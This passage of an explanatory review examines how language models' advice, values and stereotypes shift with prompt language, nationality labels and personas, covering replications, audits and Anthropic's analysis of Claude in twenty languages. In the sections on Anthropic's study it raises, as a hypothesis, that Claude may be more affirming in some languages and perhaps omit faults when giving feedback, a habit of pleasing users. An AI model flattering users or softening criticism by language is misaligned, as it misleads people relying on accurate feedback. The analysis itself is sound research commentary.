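Each model did each task 100 times per language, with no nationality label. Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Psychologists usually measure effect size with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. According to a later critique, Lu and colleagues set the temperature to 0. Each model's answers would then have varied little between runs, so even a small difference between languages could produce a large *d*.

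The shift also affected advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a test in which GPT recommended one of two slogans for an insurance company. In English it favoured the one about "your future", and in Chinese the one about "your family's future".

Lu and colleagues then told the model, in English, that it was an average person born and living in China. Its answers moved towards those it gave in Chinese, so either the language or the stated nationality was enough to produce the shift. A Chinese prompt telling the model that it was American would show which has the stronger effect when they conflict.

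These results fit the stereotype of group-minded Chinese and individualistic Americans as well as they fit earlier research on Chinese and American people. As with GPT-4's American and Korean roles, the models may also have learned the research itself, since most of the tasks came from published studies.

### A replication that found almost nothing

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, argue that the effect depends on the particular models and items tested. Lu and colleagues had tested two models with only 4 to 12 items per task and not released the items or prompts. Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four experiments and gave them to eight models in both languages.

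The average effect of language was close to zero in all four experiments, with *d* never above 0.05. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 showed no significant effect in any experiment. Qwen3, a Chinese model, showed the largest effect, rating the causes of behaviour 0.57 points higher in Chinese on a seven-point scale. On the same questions, GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 gave slightly lower ratings in Chinese.

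An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. When the models predicted how relationships would develop, GPT-4.1 gave ratings 0.23 points higher in Chinese, while Kimi K2, a Chinese model, gave ratings 0.30 points lower. The overall difference across the models was −0.004. This is evidence against a shift common to every model, but it does not show that language has no effect on any of them.

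The replication was also less close than it first appears. Sun and Wang required the models to justify their ratings, and their sample prompt told the model not to assume anything about cultural background and to give a neutral rating if the scenario lacked detail. These instructions would tend to suppress the unprompted habits that Lu and colleagues were looking for. According to Sun and Wang's summary, the models in the experiment on explaining behaviour had to respond as an "average Chinese person". If that instruction was present in both languages, the experiment compared Chinese and English with the label (D with B) rather than without it (C with A). Lu and colleagues had already found that such a label makes English answers resemble Chinese ones.

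The first experiment was meant to replace the scales on group loyalty, but the example that Sun and Wang give is about how likely two people in conflict are to get on better. That measures optimism about relationships more than loyalty to a group. The closest replication was the task with overlapping circles, which used the original picture. In that task, only ERNIE's choices changed with the language, but there were just four items.

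Sun and Wang report that *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined to publish their critique because it did not sufficiently challenge the study's conclusions. In comments to Dolan three months after the critique appeared, Zhang and Lu did not discuss the failed replication. They said they expected similar patterns in other models, but urged caution in generalizing from the two versions they had tested.

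Results were more mixed in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, ERNIE 4.5 and two image generators from the same companies and compared the results with known differences between East Asians and North Americans. The effect of language matched those differences on 8 of 18 measures, contradicted them on 7 and was absent on 3.

One task asked which two of three things go together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians are more likely to pair the seagull with the sky because the two are related, while Americans are more likely to pair it with the dog because both are animals. The models' average scores were almost identical in Chinese and English, but GPT-4o paired things by relationship more often in Chinese and ERNIE did so less often. Neither the way Chinese speakers think nor a stereotype of it can explain shifts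 in opposite directions.

The models also rated how often they would ideally feel various emotions. Americans tend to value excitement more than East Asians do, and calm less, but the models rated both higher in English. ERNIE gave calm feelings the highest possible score in all 100 English runs. Hu and colleagues suggest that English makes models more emotionally verbose, but the models answered with numbers, not text. A tendency to use the top of the scale more in English would explain the ratings better.

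### Advice for a user from a named country

The audit *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* used all four versions of the design. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether an eldest child should take a job abroad when ageing parents need support. The label was a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other models then scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The English prompts without a label averaged 4.23. The other averages, across the three models, were:

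| Country | Local language, no label | English, with label | Local language, with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.02 | 4.27 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.77 | 3.87 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.40 | 4.15 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.50 | 3.63 |

For every country, the label alone moved the score further from 4.23 than the language alone did. The difference was small for India, where Hindi without a label already lowered the score by more than a point, and large for China, Mexico and Japan. Germany was the only country whose label made the advice more individualist.

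*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* reports a label effect of *d* = −0.55 for Claude, −0.61 for GPT-5.4 and −1.21 for Gemini. For language without a label, the effects are −0.39, −0.32 and −0.75. These estimates are imprecise because the English baseline has only ten answers per model. The 95% interval for Claude's label effect includes zero (−1.35 to 0.13). Of the three language effects, only Gemini's has an interval that excludes zero.

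The scoring could also have created a label effect, because the scoring models knew the user's country and might have judged the same advice differently for an Indian and an American. Nigeria provides a check. Its "local language" in the study was English, so the Nigerian prompts without a label were the same as the baseline prompts. Their answers scored 4.17, compared with 4.23 for the baseline, so knowing the country made little difference to the scoring, at least in this case. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score to 3.78. Since nothing else changed, this is the study's cleanest evidence that labels matter.

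The opposite language effects in Claude and Gemini come from comparing D with B, which both include the label. The local language lowered Claude's score by 0.14 points and raised Gemini's by 0.14. It raised GPT-5.4's by 0.09, which was not significant. The p-values for Claude and Gemini were .017 and .034, so neither would pass a strict correction for three tests, which requires a value below .0167. The contrast is suggestive but needs replication.

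The local language made Gemini's advice more collectivist when the prompt had no label, but more individualist when it had one. This may be because a foreign label is a strong cue of cultural difference in an English prompt, but stands out less when the whole message is in the local language. Whatever the reason, researchers can't find the combined effect of language and label by measuring each separately and adding the results.

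The audit's strongest claim about stereotypes concerns Japan. The models gave more collectivist advice to users labelled in English as Japanese (3.50) than to those labelled as German (4.40), where higher scores mean more individualist. But in the audit's scores from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs, Japan was more individualist (4.07) than Germany (3.38). On this evidence, the models' advice reflected an old image of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded rather than the views of Japanese people today.

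The survey scores are too weak to support that conclusion. For four of the ten dilemmas, Japan's score is 5.00, the top of the scale, so any advice short of the maximum counts as too collectivist for Japan. Two of those four are scored against the importance of religion, including one about whether to see a therapist. The audit may also have used a wrong question. It gives the survey's question on divorce as number 45, but *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) takes its divorce question from a section numbered 177 to 195. The models did treat Japanese and German users differently, and in the stereotypical direction, but it remains uncertain whether real Japanese and German people differ in that way on these dilemmas.

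Mentioning a country also seems to matter more than switching languages when models make pictures. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), mentioning China in an English prompt raised the images' scores for power distance, or acceptance of hierarchy, by 0.31 on average. Switching from English to Chinese changed no value's score by more than 0.09. When the prompt mentioned no country, the images mostly expressed values close to those in images from prompts that mentioned the United States.

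### Writing in a language or playing one of its speakers

The study by Won and Hu deals with a more ordinary situation, in which someone asks for help with a difficult friend, partner, relative or colleague. It used four methods to see how another language changes the advice. For Korean, they worked like this:

- *Native-language answer*: the model reads the question in Korean, answers in Korean and then translates its answer into English so that the researchers can analyse it.
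- *English answer*: the model reads the question in Korean but answers in English.
- *Round trip*: the researchers translate the question into Korean and back into English, and the model answers in English without seeing any Korean.
- *Persona*: the model reads the original English question and answers in English, but the prompt begins "You are a native Korean speaker."

The main comparison is between the native-language answer and the persona. The other two methods help locate the source of a difference. If a round trip changes the advice, the translation has probably altered the question. If the model's English answer to the Korean question differs from the round-trip answer, reading Korean has affected the answer.

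Besides writing advice, the models chose one of three courses of action. They could confront the problem directly, redirect it (for example by reframing the issue or seeking mediation) or disengage. These are the percentages across all twelve languages and eight models:

| Method | Confront | Redirect | Disengage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English question | 34.1 | 52.0 | 13.9 |
| Round trip | 35.4 | 50.3 | 14.3 |
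| English answer | 30.1 | 54.6 | 15.3 |
| Native-language answer | 28.8 | 57.6 | 13.5 |
| Persona | 32.3 | 53.4 | 14.3 |

Round-trip translation made confrontation slightly more common, so meaning lost in translation can't explain why it became less common in the other languages. Most of the drop appeared when the question was in another language, whether or not the prompt told the model to answer in that language. Giving the model a native-speaker persona had a smaller effect. In the audit, by contrast, naming a country changed the advice more than changing the language did. But the persona prompt, "You are a native Korean speaker", describes the adviser, while the audit's "I am from South Korea" describes the person who needs advice. A model might adapt to a Korean user without changing much when it plays a Korean adviser.

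The choice task is a limited test of native-language advice because the final instruction was always in English and the model had to reply with an English label such as "Confrontation". The figures show how models respond to a question in another language, but not what they would recommend in a full reply written in that language.

The effect varied between groups of languages. This table gives the percentage of choices for confrontation, which was 34.1% with the original English questions:

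| Languages | Round trip | Native-language answer | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese | 33.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| Arabic, Persian, Turkish | 36.1 | 27.5 | 31.5 |
| German, Dutch, Swedish | 37.2 | 34.1 | 37.0 |
| Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | 35.3 | 30.7 | 33.4 |

The models were least confrontational in the East Asian languages and most confrontational in the Germanic ones. Some of that gap came from translation, since round-trip translation alone produced a difference of 4.2 points. But the native-language answers were 11.1 points apart, so the language itself still seems to have had an effect.

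One would expect this order if the models followed conversational norms, because directness is more acceptable in some places than in others. The order also fits the stereotypes of the blunt German and the indirect Japanese. The personas came out in the same order, which suggests that the models associate similar differences with the languages and with their speakers. People's national stereotypes tend to exaggerate differences, but the personas did not. The gap between the East Asian and Germanic personas was 9 points, slightly smaller than the gap between the native-language answers.

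The models differed more than the languages did. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation 38.4% of the time after a round trip and 19.3% of the time with native-language prompts, while Google's Gemma 4 31B chose it 48.9% and 46.3% of the time. All eight models chose confrontation less often with native-language prompts, but Claude's drop was more than twice as large as any other model's. Claude may have learned the speakers' norms better than the other models have, or it may exaggerate them. To find out which, researchers would have to ask speakers of the languages what they would recommend.

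### How the advice itself changed

GPT-4o rated the written advice for style and for practical guidance, such as help with planning what to say. A word-counting program measured positive tone. The figures below show the difference from advice given in answer to the original English question, in standardized units:

| Feature | Round trip | English answer | Native-language answer | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
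| Attention to feelings and relationships | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.38 | −0.59 |
| Emotional expressiveness | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Positive tone | +0.01 | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.18 |
| Practical guidance | −0.09 | −0.32 | −0.54 | −0.98 |

The personas used more positive words but paid less attention to the relationship and gave much less practical help. In one of Won and Hu's examples, GPT-5.5 advised someone whose boyfriend answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to". In Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship. When it played a native Korean speaker writing in English, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility.

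The loss of practical guidance seems to have little to do with the persona's nationality. Scores changed by −0.98 for the East Asian personas, −0.93 for both the Middle Eastern and Germanic ones, and −1.08 for the Romance ones. A Japanese persona and a Spanish persona should differ more than this if the effect came from their cultures. Perhaps GPT and the other models give less thorough advice when they play any ordinary person, because ordinary people don't answer with a structured plan. Testing this would have required a persona who was a native speaker of English, which Won and Hu did not include.

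Native-language answers varied more by language. Compared with English, emotional expressiveness was lowest in the East Asian languages (−0.40) and highest in the Romance ones (−0.20), which resembles the stereotype of reserved East Asians and expressive southern Europeans. But when the questions were translated into each language and back, so that the model saw only English, the figures were −0.07 for East Asian languages and +0.04 for Romance ones. This gap of 0.11 is about half the 0.20 gap between the native-language answers. The translations into Spanish, Italian and Portuguese were also the most accurate, so the Japanese answers may seem reserved partly because the translated questions had lost some of their emotion.

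A model wrote its advice in Japanese and then translated it into English, while the comparison advice was written in English. If translation flattens emotional language, every native-language answer will look a little cold. Translating the English answers into Japanese and back would show how much warmth translation removes. Without that check, the lower scores for native-language advice don't show that Japanese users get colder replies.

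The contrast between native-language answers and personas is better supported. It mostly held after two changes to the persona's wording, and Claude Sonnet 5, as a second rater, agreed with GPT-4o about the direction of 58 of 60 differences in style. Researchers therefore can't learn how a model treats Korean users by asking it in English to play a Korean. Won and Hu have no human answers for comparison, and they caution that their results aren't evidence about real communities. The questions also came from an English-language forum, so the problems may be more typical of English-speaking countries.

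### Descriptions of men and women

Human data are available for a different kind of stereotype, about men's and women's personalities. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, told six models to act as hiring managers and rate a successful candidate on a personality questionnaire. The prompts gave no information about the candidate except their sex. They were in English, Korean, Japanese or Chinese and did not name a country.

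The clearest results concern emotionality, which in this questionnaire covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. Women describe themselves as more emotional than men do in every comparison country, but the gap is more than twice as large in the United States as in South Korea. The table gives the gaps as Cohen's *d*. The human figure for Chinese comes from Hong Kong.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
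|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's self-reports | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro (Japan) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X (South Korea) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

If switching languages made models describe people as those people describe themselves, the gap would be largest in English, followed by Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Gemini's gaps follow that order, although they differ only slightly, while Claude's follow the reverse order. Four languages have only 24 possible orders, so one match among six models could easily be luck. Overall, the models show no general tendency to follow the speakers' self-reports.

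Choi and colleagues emphasize that Claude's gap in Korean is five times the Korean figure, but Claude did not necessarily exaggerate the difference fivefold. A model given only a candidate's sex may rate all women nearly alike and all men nearly alike. As with GPT-4's American and Korean roles, such a narrow spread makes a gap look large in standard deviations, even if the model's estimates of the averages are exactly right.

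Choi and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports and ratings of a stranger measure different things, and they say they are comparing only size. A better standard would be how Korean managers rate a candidate when they know only the candidate's sex. If those managers also described women as far more emotional than men, Claude would be reproducing a stereotype common in Korea; otherwise, the gap would need another explanation.

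Language also changed the content of the descriptions. For Claude, the statements that separated women from men most strongly in English were largely the same in Japanese (rank correlation .83), but much less so in Korean (.26). Switching to Korean therefore did more than strengthen the differences between women and men found in English. Some of this change may come from the questionnaire's translation, although Choi and colleagues used official versions in three languages and adapted an official one for Japanese.

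### Closer to local opinion, or not

Values surveys allow a more direct comparison, because people in many countries have answered the same questions. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular country's perspective. Native speakers corrected the translations. Changing the language and naming a country both affected the answers, but naming the country brought them closer to local opinion than using the local language did. Doing both brought them no closer than naming the country in English.

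This suggests that the models contain more information about national differences than their answers reveal when language is the only cue. That information is limited, though, and their answers remained closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan whatever the prompt. If models' usual answers are already fairly close to Japanese opinion, a label that makes their advice more collectivist, as in the audit, could move it away from what Japanese people think. The two studies used different questions and models, so no single experiment has yet shown this.

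Vicario and colleagues looked only at language. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how justifiable various actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), in the languages that survey researchers had used in each country. The answers varied considerably between languages but did not clearly group by language family. They matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Using the local language therefore did not reliably produce local values.

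The pattern also depended on the topic. GPT-4o-mini condemned tax evasion, bribery and fare dodging almost equally in every language, and more strongly than people in most countries do. If it had followed stereotypes about honest and corrupt nations, its answers should have differed most on these questions. Its answers on political violence varied more between countries than real people's answers did. Vicario and colleagues conclude that the model neither applies a single moral code everywhere nor adapts to each population.

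## Real conversations: Claude in twenty languages

Researchers wrote the questions for the experiments described so far, but in July 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 309,815 real conversations in the 20 languages most used on its chat site, Claude.ai. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, most rigorous in English and Russian, and most candid in Dutch. Several of these results fit national stereotypes poorly despite first appearances, partly because "candid" has an unusual meaning in this study.

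### How Anthropic measured values

The study took its vocabulary from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which examined hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 and listed 3,307 values. That paper defined a value as any normative consideration that a reply states or demonstrates, such as transparency. The term therefore describes the replies and doesn't imply that Claude believes in anything.

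For the 2026 study, Anthropic grouped similar values by hand, which left 339. It then sampled conversations from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, and kept only those in which Claude had to make a subjective judgment. Each of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) contributed about 5,000 conversations in each language. Sonnet 4.6 read every conversation and marked which of the 339 values appeared in Claude's replies.

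Comparing languages on 339 values one at a time would be unwieldy, so the researchers looked for values that tend to appear together. Replies marked as warm, for example, were often also marked as encouraging and positive, and less often as rigorous or accurate. A single axis from warmth to rigour can summarize all of those labels. In the usual form of this technique, a conversation's position on an axis is a weighted sum,

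position = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₃₃₉v₃₃₉

where each v is 1 if the value is present and 0 if it is absent. Values typical of one end of the axis have positive weights, and values typical of the other end have negative ones. Anthropic kept four axes. A small number of values dominate each of them:

| Axis | Main values at the first end | Main values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
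| Warmth–rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency, efficiency |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance, accommodation |
| Candour–execution | Intellectual honesty, humility, transparency | Results orientation, optimization, order |

A position on an axis shows the balance between its two ends, so a reply that corrects five mistakes may still count as warm if it contains even more encouragement. The Decoder reports that warmer replies tended to be less rigorous, and more deferential ones less cautious. But depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution. Claude may therefore lean towards execution in some language and be just as candid there as elsewhere.

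Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations. If the 339 values appeared independently of one another and counted equally, any four axes would capture only about 4/339, or 1.2%, so the values cluster. But the four axes miss the other 85% of the variation, so two languages could have the same position on all four and still differ in many other ways.

### What the controls can and cannot remove

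People may use Claude for different things in different languages. Suppose that in every language Claude gives a warm reply to 60% of requests for personal advice and to 20% of requests to edit a document. If 70% of Hindi conversations are about personal advice and the rest are about editing, 48% of the Hindi replies will be warm. If 30% of Russian conversations are about personal advice and the rest are about editing, 32% of the Russian replies will be warm. Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even though it treated the same request the same way in both languages.

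To deal with this, Anthropic had its tool identify the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and controlled for all three. The results therefore compare Claude's replies with those expected for that kind of request from that kind of user.

Claude's extra warmth in Hindi goes beyond what users' own values would predict. Controlling for those values removes at least part of any tendency for Claude to answer warm messages warmly, so it is probably not just mirroring its users, unless Sonnet 4.6 overlooked some of their warmth. Claude could still be following local norms, because people may expect encouragement from an adviser without being effusive themselves.

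The controls may not account for other differences between users. Two requests for feedback on a business plan have the same task and topic even if one plan is a beginner's first attempt and the other is ready for investors. Claude could reasonably encourage the first person and question the second. If beginners are more common among Hindi users, Claude will look warmer in Hindi for that reason.

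Users also choose which language to write in. Many Indians can write to Claude in English, and those who prefer Hindi may differ from them in age, occupation or experience with AI. Anthropic acknowledges that age, profession and region may affect the values in Claude's replies. Comparing Indian users' Hindi and English conversations would at least keep the country the same, as the experiments with nationality labels did.

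### The languages at the ends

Anthropic reports these languages at or near the ends of each axis:

| Axis | Towards the first end | Towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth–rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth–brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour–execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and affirmed people's ideas and work more often. In English and Russian, it was more likely to challenge assumptions, correct details and ask for evidence. The languages varied most on warmth–rigour and candour–execution.

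Anthropic illustrates why this could matter with a hypothetical example. Two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and might come away with different impressions of how good it is. The example leaves open whether the Hindi reply would omit some of the plan's faults, which could cost someone money, or mention them all more kindly, which would be a difference in manner. Researchers could find out by submitting one plan in both languages many times and counting the faults Claude identifies.

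The study's main text names the languages at the ends but doesn't give figures for them. Its figures for the three models give some sense of scale, although the gaps between languages could be larger or smaller. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.17 standard deviations from the overall average towards warmth, and Opus 4.6 was 0.10 towards rigour. If positions follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Sonnet 4.6 would be warmer than a random one with Opus 4.6 about 58% of the time, so someone who had one conversation with each could easily get the opposite impression.

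The text and the figures also don't quite match. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the most rigorous of the three models. But the three contributed equal numbers of conversations, so their positions should average zero. That puts Opus 4.7 at about 0.07 towards rigour, behind Opus 4.6.

Even small differences in Claude's replies between languages are unlikely to be sampling error. Each language has about 15,500 conversations, so the standard error of its average is about 1/√15,500, or 0.008 standard deviations, if the conversations are independent. A gap of 0.03 between two languages would then be statistically significant, though no user would notice it. The differences may also have causes other than language.

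### One pattern or several

Claude leans towards caution, rigour, depth and candour in English, and the opposite way on all four axes in Arabic. This looks more like a single difference that appears on every axis than like two national characters. It may be partly because the axes share some values. For example, accommodation counts towards both deference and brevity, so if Claude is more accommodating in Arabic, it will move towards both.

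Opus 4.7, the latest of the three models, leans the same way on all four axes as Claude does in English. That may be a coincidence, but it would fit Anthropic's suggestion that training works better in languages with abundant data. If the training that made Opus 4.7 cautious and candid worked best in English, Claude would be closest to Opus 4.7's general profile in English.

If this idea is right, the gap between English and Arabic should be wider in Opus 4.7 than in Opus 4.6, because the newer model would have changed more in English. If the gap is the same in both models, the cause is probably older than the training that distinguishes them. The existing data includes about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language, which is enough to check.

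### How well the results fit stereotypes

Anthropic did not compare its results with data on people. The National Character Survey, where 50 is the worldwide average, allows a rough comparison for five of the languages. The survey's agreeableness and conscientiousness traits correspond only approximately to warmth and execution, respectively.

| Claude's tendency | How people rated their typical compatriot | Do they match? |
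|---|---|---|
| Hindi: warmth | Indians: 59.3 for agreeableness | Yes |
| Arabic: warmth | Kuwaitis: 56.5; Lebanese: 44.6 | Only for Kuwait |
| Russian: rigour over warmth | Russians: 56.5 for agreeableness | No |
| English: rigour over warmth | Americans: 42.5; Canadians: 58.6 | Only for the United States |
| Indonesian: execution | Indonesians: 34.3 for conscientiousness | No |

Indonesian is the clearest mismatch. Indonesians describe their typical compatriot as far below average in conscientiousness, which includes order and the drive to achieve, yet Claude emphasises order and results more in Indonesian than in any other language. Measured personality doesn't explain this either, since observers rated real Indonesians as about average. The Russian result would only loosely fit even a foreign stereotype of cold Russians, because rigour in this study means accuracy and asking for evidence,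 neither of which requires coldness.

Anthropic finds Claude most candid in Dutch, in the sense that it admits its own errors. The Dutch have a reputation for bluntness, but a blunt person would also tell other people about their errors. That behaviour belongs to a separate axis, as part of rigour, and English and Russian are at the rigorous end. If Claude were imitating a blunt Dutch person, Dutch should be there too. Claude may simply make more mistakes in Dutch than in English and therefore have more to admit.

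Two other well-known stereotypes don't match the extremes. Claude is most rigorous in English and Russian, though Germans have a reputation for precision, and most deferential in Arabic, though the Japanese have a reputation for deference. German and Japanese are almost certainly among the 20 languages, and either could be a close second on its axis. Even so, a reader who had guessed the extremes from stereotypes would probably have got several wrong.

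Stereotypes are easier to match to a ranking after seeing it. Suppose that speakers of eight of the 20 languages have a reputation for warmth somewhere in the world. If Claude's ranking were random, the warmest language would be one of those eight 40% of the time, and the two warmest would both be about 15% of the time (8/20 × 7/19). The rankings have eight ends to explain, and if each had a 40% chance of matching some stereotype, about three would match by luck.

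### Which languages would separate the explanations

Hindi and Arabic are poor test cases because several explanations predict the same result. Their speakers have a reputation for warmth in many places, politeness may be a local norm, and there is much less Hindi and Arabic text online than English or Russian. The languages between the extremes are more informative:

| Language | If Claude follows stereotypes | If the amount of text decides |
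|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Italian | Warm, near Hindi and Arabic | Rigorous, near English and Russian |
| German | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Czech | Rigorous | Warmer than English and Russian |

Spanish would be the best language to test first. It has an enormous amount of text, and its speakers are often stereotyped as warm, although the stereotypes vary between Spanish-speaking countries. If Spanish scored close to Hindi, that would count against the explanation based on the amount of text. German would not help to separate the two explanations, but a warm score there would count against both.

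Czech would be a useful test, whether or not it is among the 20 languages, because Czechs stereotype themselves as less agreeable than they score on personality tests. If the model were cold in Czech, that would suggest it had learned the stereotype. Warmth could reflect either the measured trait or a shortage of Czech training text. Distinguishing between those would require testing a language that has little training text and whose speakers score low on agreeableness.

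Indonesian could test whether Claude has absorbed the association between hot climates and reputations for warmth. If it has, Claude should be nearly as warm in Indonesian as in Hindi and Arabic, and also in Portuguese, since most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil. Anthropic says Claude emphasizes different values in both Indonesian and Portuguese than in English, but the tendency it singles out for Indonesian is execution, not warmth.

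Claude is more candid in Dutch than in English, German, French or Spanish, although all four have more text. This suggests that the amount of text doesn't explain everything, even though Claude leans towards candour in English, which has the most text, and away from it in Arabic, which has less. The kind of text, such as the share of professional writing, may matter more here than the amount.

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for software developers, also gives indirect evidence of how well Claude works in each language. It lists scores on a test that human translators put into many languages. The strongest model listed, from 2025, has similar scores in Hindi, Arabic, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. If Claude is warmer in languages it commands less well, it should be about as warm in Korean, Japanese and Chinese as in Hindi and Arabic, so a much lower warmth score in Korean would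 count against that explanation. However, a model can answer test questions well in a language without much training in that language on how to behave, so the test scores can't rule out a lack of such training.

Limited data alone also doesn't explain why Claude is warmer and less cautious in Arabic. Anthropic's guidance asks for both warmth and caution, so if training on it were simply less effective in Arabic, one would expect less of both. Perhaps the habit of pleasing users carries over to other languages more easily than the habit of challenging them.

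To test whether Claude is following conversational norms, researchers could ask experienced advisers in India and Russia to comment on the same business plan in their own languages, and label the comments with the same 339 values. If the Indian advisers were warmer than the Russian ones by a similar amount, Claude's manner would match local practice. If they were just as critical as the Russians, Claude's extra warmth would have come from somewhere else.

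### A Claude model as the judge

Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned all the labels. It could have mistaken a language's ordinary politeness for warmth. Hindi and Arabic have conventional courtesies that speakers use with strangers and that sound affectionate when translated literally into English. Anthropic mentions polite language as typical of Claude's warmth in those two languages. The list of values is also in English, so the labeller had to fit Hindi and Arabic manners to English terms.

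Anthropic reviewed some labels by hand and tested the labeller on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, The Decoder reports. A conversation should get the same labels in every language if its meaning hasn't changed, so any consistent difference must come from the labeller or the translation. Anthropic does not rule out that some bias remains.

A translation test detects a general bias well, such as rating anything written in Hindi as warmer, but it may miss a bias that depends on idiom. A reply translated from English tends to keep its English manner and may lack the courtesies Claude uses when it writes in Hindi from the start. If Sonnet 4.6 wrongly counts those courtesies as warmth, the error will affect its ratings of real Hindi conversations but not of translated ones. Native speakers who read the original replies would be better able to notice this.

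The size of the test also limits how small a bias it can detect. If the effect of translation on warmth scores varied by one standard deviation across conversations, a test with all 800 conversations in each of the eight languages could miss a bias of up to about 0.07 standard deviations. With only 100 conversations per language, it could miss one of about 0.2, which is larger than most of the differences between the models and the overall average. The 12 languages that the test left out would also have to be checked separately for bias.

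Nagao and colleagues' two AI raters gave noticeably different scores to the same dialogues, so the choice of labeller may matter here too. A second labeller from another company could show whether Claude's results also depend on that choice. A few hundred conversations in each language, rather than all 309,815, would be enough to find a large disagreement.

Anthropic is somewhat reassured that the axes match people's impressions of the models. For example, users had complained that Opus 4.7 hedges, and it scored as the most cautious. But some of those impressions came from Anthropic's own staff and from its announcement of Sonnet 4.6, so, as The Decoder points out, the match isn't an independent check. The impressions are also about differences between models rather than between languages. Few people use Claude in both Hindi and Russian, so there are no comparable impressions of how its manner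 changes between them.

### Tests outside Anthropic

Evidence on other developers' models comes from prepared questions rather than from their users' conversations. The magazine The Argument asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp survey questions and requests for advice in several languages. Human translators produced the French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese versions. Each model answered each question three times per language because its answers could vary substantially even within one language.

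The article concludes that the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, the idea that language shapes how people think, is probably as false for AI models as it is for people. That doesn't contradict Anthropic's findings, because the two projects measured different things. Claude could give the same career advice in Hindi and English and still be more encouraging in Hindi. If so, users in different languages get a different tone but much the same substance, which would make the business-plan example less worrying.

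A more recent study seems to have found the opposite, at least for Chinese. *Selon cette nouvelle étude, les chatbots IA changent de "personnalité"* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers tested five models and found them more open-minded when people wrote to them in Mandarin. If "open-minded" refers to the Big Five trait of openness, this conflicts with Shao and colleagues, whose nine models scored lower on openness in Chinese. The studies tested different sets of models, so both results could be correct.

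Baluta's small test avoided the problem of users asking for different things by using one vague message, which Claude answered more warmly in English than in German. Anthropic's ranking implies the reverse, since it places English and Russian at the rigorous end. Three replies to one prompt can't outweigh thousands of conversations, but the disagreement shows how much an impression of Claude's manner can depend on the request. In English, someone who sounds hurt may get more sympathy than someone who wants a report checked.

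None of these tests measures how people talk to one another. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) does compare Claude with people, using data from 90 nations. Claude Sonnet answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey on which countries differ widely, both as survey questions and as requests for advice. Repeating this in 20 languages would show whether Claude's opinions move towards those of each language's speakers. But it would reveal little about warmth or rigour, because the survey covers what people believe, not how they give advice.

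Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's analysis because the conversations are private, but that may be starting to change. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A similar arrangement could let linguists choose the labels and native speakers check them, without giving either group users' names.

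## Evidence from text: where the differences may come from

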